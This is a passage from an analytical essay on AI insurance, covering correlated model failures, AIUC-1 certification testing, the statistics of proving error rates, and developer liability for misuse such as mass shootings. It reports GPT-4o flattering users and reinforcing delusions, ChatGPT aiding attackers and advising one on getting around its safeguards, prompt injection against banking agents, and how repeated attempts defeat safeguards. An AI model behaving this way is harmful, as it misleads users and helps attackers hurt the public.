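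The Geneva Association also commissioned a survey of 600 people who make or influence corporate insurance decisions in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. More than 90% wanted cover for generative AI risks, and more than two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Jia and colleagues call this willingness surprisingly high and advise caution, since survey respondents don't have to pay what they say they would. Even if the answers are sincere, an extra 10% would not pay for much checking of a system. A company that spends $50,000 a year on insurance would add $5,000, well below the £15,000 mentioned earlier for a cybersecurity assessment.

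The survey also found that businesses that had suffered severe AI failures wanted insurance more than others did, but frequent minor failures did not necessarily increase demand. This suggests that ordinary errors are not buyers' main worry, which is sensible because a company can pay for small mistakes itself, and most would fall below the deductible anyway. Insurers may therefore never hear about the most common mistakes.

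Forecasts of the market's size vary too widely to be a good guide to demand. Deloitte predicted that AI insurance would bring in $4.7 billion a year worldwide by 2032. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist predicted a $500 billion market for insuring AI agents by 2030, more than a hundred times as much, according to Fortune (2025).

### One fault, thousands of claims

Insurance works best when customers' accidents are unrelated. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It can expect about 100 claims, or $100 million. If the accidents are unrelated, it will almost never get more than 130 claims, so it can survive on a modest reserve.

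Now suppose all 10,000 customers use the same AI model, and the 1% is the yearly chance of a fault in the model that harms them all. The expected loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Under Europe's one-in-200-year rule, it would need about $10 billion available instead of about $130 million. It would have to charge customers for keeping that money ready, even though no customer had become riskier.

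The second case is closer to how businesses use AI. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supply the models for more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update about a week later because the model had begun to flatter users and reinforce their delusions. A similar update that made a model slightly too willing to approve refunds or loans could reach thousands of businesses overnight. CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of Aon as saying that insurers cannot afford a developer's mistake "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

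One fault at a single business can also cause many claims. Lyons gives the example of a factory whose badly calibrated AI camera passes a whole run of defective products, so that a fault that would once have spoiled a single unit leads to thousands of identical claims. The common cause could also be legal, such as an appeals court ruling that makes many deployers liable for something none of them had expected to pay for.

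Total dependence on one model is the extreme case. Many companies that build on these models keep a second supplier ready, and each developer offers several models that fail in different ways. A backup helps much less when a model keeps giving plausible but wrong answers than when it stops working, because everyone notices an outage.

Insurers have responded by keeping limits low and excluding some failures that begin with the model's developer, such as large-scale outages. Trout and colleagues recommend such exclusions for losses that insurers cannot yet handle. The exclusions weaken the earlier argument that an insurer with many customers using one model would look for faults in it. An insurer that excludes those faults has reason to check only what each customer has added, and deployers bear the loss from a faulty model they cannot repair.

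Such an exclusion is also difficult to apply. If an airline's chatbot wrongly promises a refund, the cause might be the model, the airline's instructions or an outdated document it retrieved. Without detailed logs, the insurer could not prove that the developer was responsible. To enforce the exclusion, an insurer therefore has to require customers to keep logs, which might be more useful to them than the insurance cover.

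### Policies that name AI

Meanwhile, a small market for insuring AI systems is growing. Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a target for an AI system's accuracy or error rate, and the policy pays if measured performance falls below it. For some losses, the policy pays even if no one sues the customer. For example, Munich Re has evaluated a mortgage-screening tool and insured its performance.

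This trigger avoids a problem that sceptics found in cyber insurance, where lawyers discouraged companies from writing down what had gone wrong. An aiSure customer has to measure errors to get paid, and the insurer cannot use a better courtroom defence to reduce a payout for measured underperformance. But the insurer and customer need to agree on what counts as an error, which is possible for a tool that checks mortgage documents and much harder for a chatbot that gives advice about anything.

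Armilla, which sells policies backed by insurers in the Lloyd's market, covers legal costs and damages when an AI model underperforms. Its policy explicitly includes hallucinations and other inaccuracies, with limits of up to $25 million per customer. AIUC offers up to $50 million in coverage for AI agents, and its customers include ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. Testudo entered the market in January 2026 with a policy for medium and large businesses that use generative AI. A lawsuit triggers the policy, which covers claims made while it is in force. Testudo's costs therefore depend on how often people sue as well as how often AI fails, so better legal defense could lower them without reducing AI errors.

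Some established insurers have added AI cover to their existing products. CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven kinds of policy in June 2026, and underwriters at Beazley ask structured questions about how a customer governs AI before they agree to cover it. AXA XL's extension to its cyber policy covers companies that develop or run their own generative models, but not those that only use a service such as ChatGPT. A company that controls its model is easier to insure than most deployers, which lack that control, because the insurer can ask how the company built and tested the model.

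### What AIUC-1 tests

AIUC has also written a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, which it released in 2025 and revises every quarter. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes how a company gets certified. AIUC first helps it fix gaps in its policies and software. It then tests the working system against realistic attacks, looking for hallucinations, leaks of private data, harmful answers, unsafe use of tools and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the system reads. An independent audit follows. BSI, the British standards organisation, says in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that it audits the company's policies, processes and operational controls.

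To pass AIUC-1, a company must reach set benchmarks in standardised tests every quarter. ISO 42001, the comparable standard from the International Organization for Standardization, requires reliability testing but sets no benchmark and does not mention hallucinations. AIUC-1 requires specific safeguards against hallucinations, such as filters that check whether an answer is grounded in a source, and citations that users can follow. This comparison comes from a report by Trout and colleagues, who disclose that AIUC employs three of them.

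AIUC writes the standard, helps companies meet it, runs the tests and sells insurance to companies that pass. A certifier that didn't also sell insurance would be tempted to pass everybody. AIUC argues that insurance corrects this temptation, because whoever covers a bad system has to pay when it fails. The argument is good to the extent that the people who decide which companies pass also share the losses.

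An AIUC-1 certificate covers only part of what makes a system reliable. The standard has no controls for the developer of the underlying model, so a voice company can certify its own agent without anyone examining how OpenAI or Google trained the model beneath it. The certificate also gives a company no reason to improve further once it has passed. But certification produces pass and fail rates for each kind of risk, according to ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1?*, and an insurer could use those rates to offer lower premiums to customers with more reliable systems.

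### How much a test can prove

What an insurer can reward depends on what it can measure. Suppose it runs n independent trials of a system and sees no failures. If the true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The insurer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any error rate that would make this chance less than 5%. The highest rate it cannot rule out is approximately

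p = 3/n

Zero failures in 3,000 trials shows an error rate below about 0.1%. To show a rate below one in a million, an insurer would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

A rule that allows no failures can also reject good systems. A system that errs once in 10,000 uses, ten times better than the insurer requires, would still fail the 3,000-trial test about a quarter of the time. The insurer could instead run 7,750 trials and allow up to three failures. This would prove the same 0.1% limit on the error rate, and the good system would fail less than 1% of the time.

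The cost decides how far an insurer will go. Imagine a deployer whose system has a million uses a year, with an expected payout of $8 per error, and a test that costs 10 cents per trial:

| Error rate | Expected payouts per year | Clean trials needed to show it | Cost of the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $80,000 | 300 | $30 |
| 0.1% | $8,000 | 3,000 | $300 |
| One in a million | $8 | 3 million | $300,000 |

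An insurer can afford to reward a customer for reducing errors from 1% to 0.1%, because a 3,000-trial test costing $300 justifies cutting the premium by up to $72,000. A further reduction to one in a million would save less than $8,000 a year in payouts, so the insurer could offer very little for it, and proving that rate would cost $300,000. If an expert had to check each answer for $5, the first test would cost $15,000 and the second $15 million.

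Deployers could fund more trials by sharing a test. If 100 such deployers used exactly the same system, their combined savings would approach $800,000 a year and could pay for 3 million trials. But deployers' systems are rarely identical and rarely stay the same for long. Four quarterly tests of an unchanged system add up to 12,000 trials, enough to show an error rate below 0.025%, but the insurer has to start again after a major update.

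The trials must also resemble real use. Three thousand versions of the same 30 questions reveal little more than the 30 questions would. A test of this size is also nearly useless if the failures that matter are rare and expensive. Suppose one agent sends $1 million to the wrong account once in every million payments, and another does so ten times as often. If each makes a million payments a year, the insurer should expect to lose $1 million a year on the first and $10 million on the second. Yet either agent would almost certainly pass 3,000 trials without an error. The insurer cannot tell them apart, so it will probably charge both extra for the uncertainty or set a coverage limit low enough that it can absorb the loss if it has misjudged the risk.

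### Whether a better result lowers the premium

The clearest evidence that insurers reward reliable AI systems comes from aiSure. Jia and colleagues report that Munich Re's experts examine a customer's system and that the price depends on its error rate. They do not say how much the price changes, so it is unclear whether the saving would pay for a better system. Still, in the model discussed earlier, this kind of premium keeps a firm's incentive intact, and few cyber insurers offered anything like it.

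The evidence on AIUC-1 is about whether companies can get cover at all, not whether they pay less for it. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers reward companies for adopting robust standards and use test scores when setting prices, but this is what AIUC wants the market to do and doesn't show that anyone has received a discount. Browne Jacobson's *When AI goes off-script* likewise predicts that companies with weak control over autonomous AI may face higher premiums or restricted cover. But the law firm advises underwriters to ask whether a company has written policies on AI use, and cyber insurers learned little about what staff actually did from similar questions.

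Insurers have rewarded safer practice before. According to Trout and colleagues, American anaesthetists who adopted new safety practices got 15% to 25% off their malpractice premiums. Those practices were the same for every patient, and years of claims had shown which accidents they might prevent. AI insurers can test how often a system is wrong, but they have hardly any claims to show how much a wrong answer will cost them.

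A certificate may be worth more to an AI company than any discount on its insurance. ElevenLabs presents AIUC-1 certification as a way to show large customers that its voice agents are safe to use. If those customers choose certified suppliers, each supplier has a reason to pass the tests even if passing doesn't lower its premium. Suppliers then have a reason to aim only for the error rate the tests require, because a system that does far better gets the same certificate as one that barely passes.

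### What exclusions do to reliability

CSIS regards the exclusions as a lost opportunity. A business without insurance has no underwriter to ask how it tests its chatbot. It may also stop using AI altogether, which would reduce AI errors only by reducing AI use.

The same exclusions can also make a business more careful. Once its insurer stops paying for AI mistakes, the firm in the model again bears the full cost of each error. If it can choose its own error rate, it will cut errors back to a third of the market level. Trout and colleagues partly agree, calling exclusions a healthy correction that reduces moral hazard, but they want insurers to follow them with explicit cover.

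For now, the case for exclusions is stronger than CSIS allows. The Lloyd's survey found that underwriters usually didn't check chatbots under silent cover, so excluding AI ends payouts without reducing inspections. Exclusions also create customers for the insurers that do inspect, because a business that believes its ordinary policy covers AI has little reason to buy another one and submit to quarterly tests. In cyber insurance, exclusions also came before specialist policies, although most of those policies never rewarded good security very well.

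Businesses can respond to an exclusion only if they know about it. More than 60% of the medium-sized and large companies in the Geneva Association's survey believed that their insurance already covered generative AI. Some probably did have that cover in 2025 but will lose it at their next renewal. Fenwick warns that insurers may narrow cover through definitions and application forms, without adding a conspicuous exclusion, so that a customer discovers the gap only when it makes a claim, after the error has happened.

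Small firms may not respond even if they do know. A large claim may exceed what they can pay, and without insurance the person they harmed may never recover the full loss. They are also the least willing to buy specialist cover. Fewer than 40% of the smallest companies in the survey would pay 10% more for it, compared with over 70% of medium-sized and large ones.

Large deployers are therefore the most likely to respond to the exclusions by demanding better AI. A bank that has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes can test several models before signing a contract and switch developers if the error rate rises. The original developer would then lose revenue because its model was unreliable, even though no insurer had examined the model.

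## Whether the pressure extends to catastrophic misuse

A bank that tests several models before buying one will look for wrong answers about loans. It has little reason to check whether the model would help a stranger plan a biological attack, since most of the victims would not be its customers. Lawsuits could still give the developer a reason to consider those victims, but only if the victims had a good chance of winning and the developer had enough to lose. An insurer could add to the pressure if it covered such attacks and charged developers with better safeguards less.

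### What the victims must prove

Victims of an attack would probably have no contract with the developer, just as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had none to cover its loss when OpenAI's models breached its systems in July 2026. The victims would most likely sue for negligence. RAND's 2024 primer on American law, *Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, divides such a claim into duty, breach, factual causation and proximate cause. If someone used a chatbot to plan an attack on a city's water supply, the victims would have to show that the developer owed them reasonable care and failed to take it, that the attack would not have happened otherwise, and that the carelessness was closely enough connected to the harm for the law to hold the developer responsible.

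The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) lists three other grounds for damages: product liability, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and an employer's responsibility for its employees, which courts might extend to AI agents. All three still require proof of causation.

Proving that AI caused harm is difficult even in accidents. Lior (2024) notes in *Holding AI Accountable* that legal scholars have largely avoided the issue for this reason. In a deliberate attack, the attacker may also have used textbooks, search engines and several chatbots, and has no reason to reveal which of them helped.

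In a civil case, the victim must normally show that the harm would more likely than not have been avoided without the defendant's carelessness. Suppose attackers succeed 40% of the time without a model and 60% of the time with it. The model increases successful attacks by half, but two thirds of the attackers who succeeded with it would have succeeded anyway. On these figures alone, no victim could show that the model probably made the difference, so the developer would owe them nothing. Such evidence would be enough only if the model more than doubled an attacker's chance of success.

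A developer can also argue that the attacker would have used another company's model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in April 2026 that open Chinese models would match his company's newest model at hacking within a year and a half. Anyone can download an open model and run it privately, so its developer may have no record of what the attacker asked.

The attacker's own decision to commit a crime is a further obstacle to liability. Courts sometimes hold a business responsible for a crime it should have foreseen and guarded against, such as a landlord who ignored repeated break-ins, but they have been less willing to hold sellers responsible. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who was first author on the RAND primer, cites rulings that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences.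 He also imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. He thinks virtually all courts would refuse to hold the developer liable merely for releasing it.

His main reason is that general-purpose models benefit many people who never pay the developer. If the developer had to pay for every misuse, it would have a strong reason to refuse harmless requests too. But he calls it indefensible to hold that developers should never pay for misuse, and he leaves open how far their duty should extend.

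Weil's proposal to treat the most advanced AI as abnormally dangerous would let victims recover damages without proving negligence. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts would adopt it without new legislation. Courts have generally applied that rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, and an activity no longer qualifies as abnormally dangerous once it becomes common. Dangerous AI abilities are likely to become common as more companies catch up with the leading developers.

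### Suits over shootings

Several lawsuits could soon settle part of this question. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The widow of one victim sued OpenAI in May 2026, after state authorities disclosed that ChatGPT had given the gunman information about weapons and the timing and location of an attack (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). OpenAI answered that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported in October that she has also had to argue that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company. Florida's attorney general is conducting a separate criminal investigation of OpenAI over the shooting (WNYC, *Florida sues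 OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*).

OpenAI will find it harder to say it could not have known about the shooter who killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The company had banned her account the previous June, but she opened another. British Columbia's government is suing OpenAI, alleging that its leaders rejected an internal recommendation to alert the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). People who were at the school filed 30 more complaints in September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting*).

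OpenAI has asked the federal court in California to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, schools and gun laws (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). On 3 December the judge ordered OpenAI to make public most of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, but not those about weapons and explosives (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). *Mother Jones* had already reported that ChatGPT advised the shooter on how to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

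Other suits concern smaller crimes. One, filed in November, alleges that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a personalised plan for murdering her husband, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. Another concerns a man who killed his mother and himself. OpenAI lost an early motion in that case in April, but Courthouse News reported that the ruling was about whether the federal case should give way to a similar one in state court, so it left causation undecided. By early December, none of these cases had produced a reported ruling on whether a user's crime ends the developer's responsibility.

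An article in Lawfare argues that the threat of a costly judgment or settlement can make a developer more careful before any court rules. But the kind of care it encourages depends on the grounds for liability. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs stress that OpenAI knew of the danger and did not call the police. If they win on that ground, developers will have more reason to report dangerous users promptly than to make their models harder to misuse. Prompt reporting might also stop someone planning a biological attack.

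Developers may even decide to look less closely at suspicious conversations, for the same reason that a company might avoid logging its chatbot's mistakes. Ramakrishnan considers this a general flaw in relying on lawsuits, because society depends on developers to discover new dangers. He concludes that the government needs to regulate AI development in advance.

### What a developer stands to lose

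If courts awarded $10 million per death, the eight deaths at Tumbler Ridge would cost OpenAI $80 million. An attack that killed 10,000 people would cost it $100 billion. Ramakrishnan gives an example of how a harm larger than a developer's assets could affect its choice of safeguards. The developer has $5 billion, and a catastrophe would do $200 billion of damage:

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Developer's expected loss if always liable |
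|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, but under strict liability the developer would choose the basic one, because its cost and expected loss total $60 million, compared with $75 million for the advanced programme and $205 million for the comprehensive one.

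Ramakrishnan argues that negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to choose one of the better programmes, since a careful firm may owe nothing. His figures support this only for the advanced programme. If courts accepted that programme as reasonable care, the developer would spend $50 million in total, which is less than $60 million. If they insisted on the comprehensive programme, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, so it would do better to choose the basic programme and risk bankruptcy.

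This developer is small by current standards. A developer with more than $30 billion to lose would adopt the comprehensive programme if negligence law required it, and one with more than $37.5 billion would do so under strict liability. OpenAI's owners had far more than that at stake in mid-2026. The difficulty of proof is the bigger weakness for a catastrophe of this size. If victims could win only one case in ten, even a developer able to pay the full $200 billion would adopt only the advanced programme under either rule, because its expected cost with that programme would be $150 million, compared with at least $200 million for the comprehensive one.

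### What insurers leave out

Trout's remark that insurers will never replace the police applies to attackers, but not to developers that carelessly fail to stop them. California law similarly forbids insurers to pay for a policyholder's own wilful acts but allows them to cover negligence. A developer might lose its cover if its managers knew that a safeguard did not work and deliberately released the model anyway.

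Many policies exclude the worst harms an attacker might cause. Standard American general liability policies exclude war. CL370, a clause that London insurers have used since 2003, excludes radioactive contamination and harm from chemical, biological and electromagnetic weapons. Cyber policies commonly exclude failures of power, telecommunications and other infrastructure that the customer does not control.

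War exclusions have proved difficult to apply to cyberattacks. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the American and British governments blamed on Russia's military, cost the drug company Merck about $1.4 billion. Insurers cited a war exclusion and refused to pay, but New Jersey courts ruled that the exclusion did not apply. In 2022 Lloyd's told its insurers that their specialist cyber policies must exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

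Insurers did not write these clauses with chatbots in mind, and whether a clause applies depends on the attacker and the weapon. A war exclusion probably would not apply to a terrorist acting without a government's help. If the developer's policy contained CL370, that clause would apply to a biological weapon no matter who used it. A developer must check each exclusion against each kind of attack to be sure which attacks its insurance covers.

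Even a policy without these exclusions has a limit. If an attack did $1 billion of damage, the $50 million that AIUC offers would cover 5% of it. The developer would bear the rest, so it still has a reason to prevent such an attack. But an insurer that expects to pay so little has no reason to examine the developer's safeguards against biological weapons. Schwarcz and Wolff also worry that if insurers offer only small policies for catastrophic risks, some companies will ignore those risks.

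### How developers cover themselves

OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by Insurance Journal (2025). One of the newspaper's sources said the real figure was much lower, and all of them agreed that the cover fell far short of the claims OpenAI might face. CSIS still gave $300 million as OpenAI's reported maximum in 2026, when the company was worth nearly 3,000 times that amount.

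The main worry at the time was copyright. Anthropic had agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, for pirating about half a million books to train its chatbot, according to S&P Global. It is paying from its own funds, and the settlement is five times OpenAI's reported insurance cover, so a lawsuit can clearly cost a developer a great deal without an insurer's involvement. But the authors accused Anthropic of its own copying, so they did not have to connect it to a crime that someone else chose to commit.

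Both companies considered using investors' money to settle lawsuits. OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). PYMNTS reported that OpenAI also discussed putting some of its money into a captive, an insurance company it would own. A captive would help OpenAI have cash ready for a claim but, as Trout warned, would put little new pressure on its owner to be careful.

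State penalties are much smaller than that settlement. SB 53, the California law that Schwarcz and Wolff approve of, caps the penalty at $1 million even for an incident that does more than $1 billion of damage. But the cap applies only to the state's penalty for breaking SB 53's rules, not to what victims can claim in a lawsuit. The law may even help victims, because a developer that departs from its published safety plan gives them evidence of carelessness. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to disclose how they guard against large-scale misuse.

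### Why fewer mistakes do not stop an attacker

A company that wants fewer ordinary errors cares about how often its AI system fails on average. An attacker needs it to fail once and can keep trying. If a safeguard gives way with probability s on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it gives way at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

| Chance of failure on each attempt | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 attempts |
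|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |

A business may be satisfied with a chatbot that gives one wrong answer in 1,000. But a safeguard with the same failure rate will probably fail at least once if an attacker makes 1,000 attempts. To keep the attacker's chance of success across those attempts below 1%, the developer needs to cut the failure rate by a factor of about 100, to one in 100,000.

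Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts, and if someone publishes a working method, others can use it on their first attempt. But 1,000 slight variations on a request that the model always refuses may achieve nothing. An answer is also only part of an attack, since a would-be poisoner still needs materials and skill.

By the earlier formula, testers could show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 with 300,000 clean trials, which would cost only $30,000 at 10 cents each. But a real attacker will look for a kind of attack that the testers missed.

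A developer can also limit the number of attempts. Suppose it notices one in ten failed attempts and permanently bans the user. An attacker with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt then has only about a 1% chance of succeeding before being caught, the same as if the safeguard were 100 times more reliable. If the attacker can open ten accounts, the chance rises to about 9.5%. The Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account shows the importance of keeping banned users out.

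Making a model more accurate for ordinary customers provides none of these protections. It may even help attackers, since a chatbot that often got its chemistry wrong would be of little use to a terrorist. In Ramakrishnan's example, greater accuracy helps a beginner learn to hack from an excellent programming teacher.

### How better products could help anyway

Companies pay for some kinds of resistance to attack. A bank does not want its AI agent to transfer money because of an instruction hidden in an email, so it may choose a supplier whose agents have passed tests like AIUC-1's. To pass, suppliers build tools to detect suspicious requests and hire people who are good at attacking AI systems. A developer could use the same tools and people to test whether its models would help someone make a weapon.

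A bank that buys an AI agent wants it to obey the bank and ignore instructions from strangers. When a terrorist uses a chatbot, the chatbot has to refuse its own user. An agent could resist every hidden instruction and still do whatever its owner asked. Some methods help with both problems, but a developer can do well at blocking hidden instructions, which businesses pay for, and still do badly at refusing dangerous users.

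Developers may benefit more directly from protecting a model against theft. The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are among a developer's most valuable property. A rival or foreign government that stole them could run the model without the developer's monitoring and could remove its safeguards. Ramakrishnan counts poor protection of the weights among the ways developers create a risk of misuse. Developers would want to prevent this theft even if they did not care about misuse, because they could lose customers if a model were stolen.

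Developers also have reputations to protect. Sam Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police, and the company later fought to keep the shooter's conversations secret. A developer whose model had helped someone start an epidemic could expect a far worse reaction. Ramakrishnan cites a claim that several studies have found that the reputational harm from lawsuits is a stronger deterrent than the financial cost.

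Reputation may deter companies less when the victims are strangers to the company. Part of the evidence that it deters them comes from Karpoff and Lott (1993), which studied fraud, and customers have an obvious reason to avoid a company that cheats them. In 2005, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found that companies caught breaking environmental laws lost about as much market value as the legal penalties cost them, so the damage to their reputations added little. A mass killing would alarm people much more than most pollution does, but reputation can deter a developer only if the developer expects people to find out which model the attacker used.

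### Who pays for safeguards against mass harm

No insurer is publicly known to offer developers a lower premium for better safeguards against biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The earlier example suggests that this is because an insurer never pays more than the policy limit. Moving from the basic to the comprehensive programme costs a developer an extra $190 million and reduces the expected harm by $1.8 billion. But an insurer that had sold the developer a $300 million policy would save only $2.7 million on average, so it could afford to cover less than 1.5% of the extra cost.

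Insurers that cover victims have more to gain. If hackers used an AI model to attack thousands of companies, cyber insurers might have to pay most of them. An insurer that pays a claim can usually sue whoever was responsible for the loss, so cyber insurers could in principle recover some of the money from the developer. But they would face the same problems of proof as the victims, and courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses. They could more easily offer lower premiums to companies with good defences, though they have a poor record of doing so.

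Most customers have little reason to pay for misuse safeguards, and some find them a nuisance. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it routed questions on some sensitive subjects, including cybersecurity, to a less capable model. Customers with legitimate questions on these subjects therefore get weaker answers. OpenAI lets security professionals use its models for riskier work if they verify their identity. These professionals value the models' most dangerous abilities and would pay less if a safeguard blocked their access.

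Some of the organisations most at risk from cyberattacks do want protection. Anthropic gave an especially powerful model to operators of critical infrastructure and certain others before releasing it more widely, which let them look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had the same tool. A power company might pay well for this head start, but it would improve only its own network's defences, and other companies would still depend on the developer's safeguards.

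Nobody can sell a comparable head start against a pandemic to individual customers. Nearly everyone is at risk, and each person would benefit from a developer's safeguards whether or not they had paid for them. Governments usually pay for this kind of protection or require others to pay for it. According to CSIS, the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The restrictions affected the company's sales without a lawsuit or an insurance claim.
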